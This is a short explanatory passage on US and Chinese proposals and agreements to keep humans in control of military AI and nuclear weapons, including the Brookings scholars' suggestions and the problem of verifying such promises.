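Human control of nuclear weapons is the safeguard with the most political support. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in November 2024. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese scholar propose further safeguards, which The Straits Times describes in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University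 wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

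A rule about nuclear launches would require a person to decide before an exchange could become nuclear, but it would not prevent a drone from starting the exchange by mistakenly sinking a patrol boat. Petrov's case shows that a person's decision can matter, although he was reporting an alarm, not deciding on a launch, and a more obedient officer might have passed it on as real. Neither government can easily check that the other is keeping its promise, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer in a command centre is free to doubt the software.
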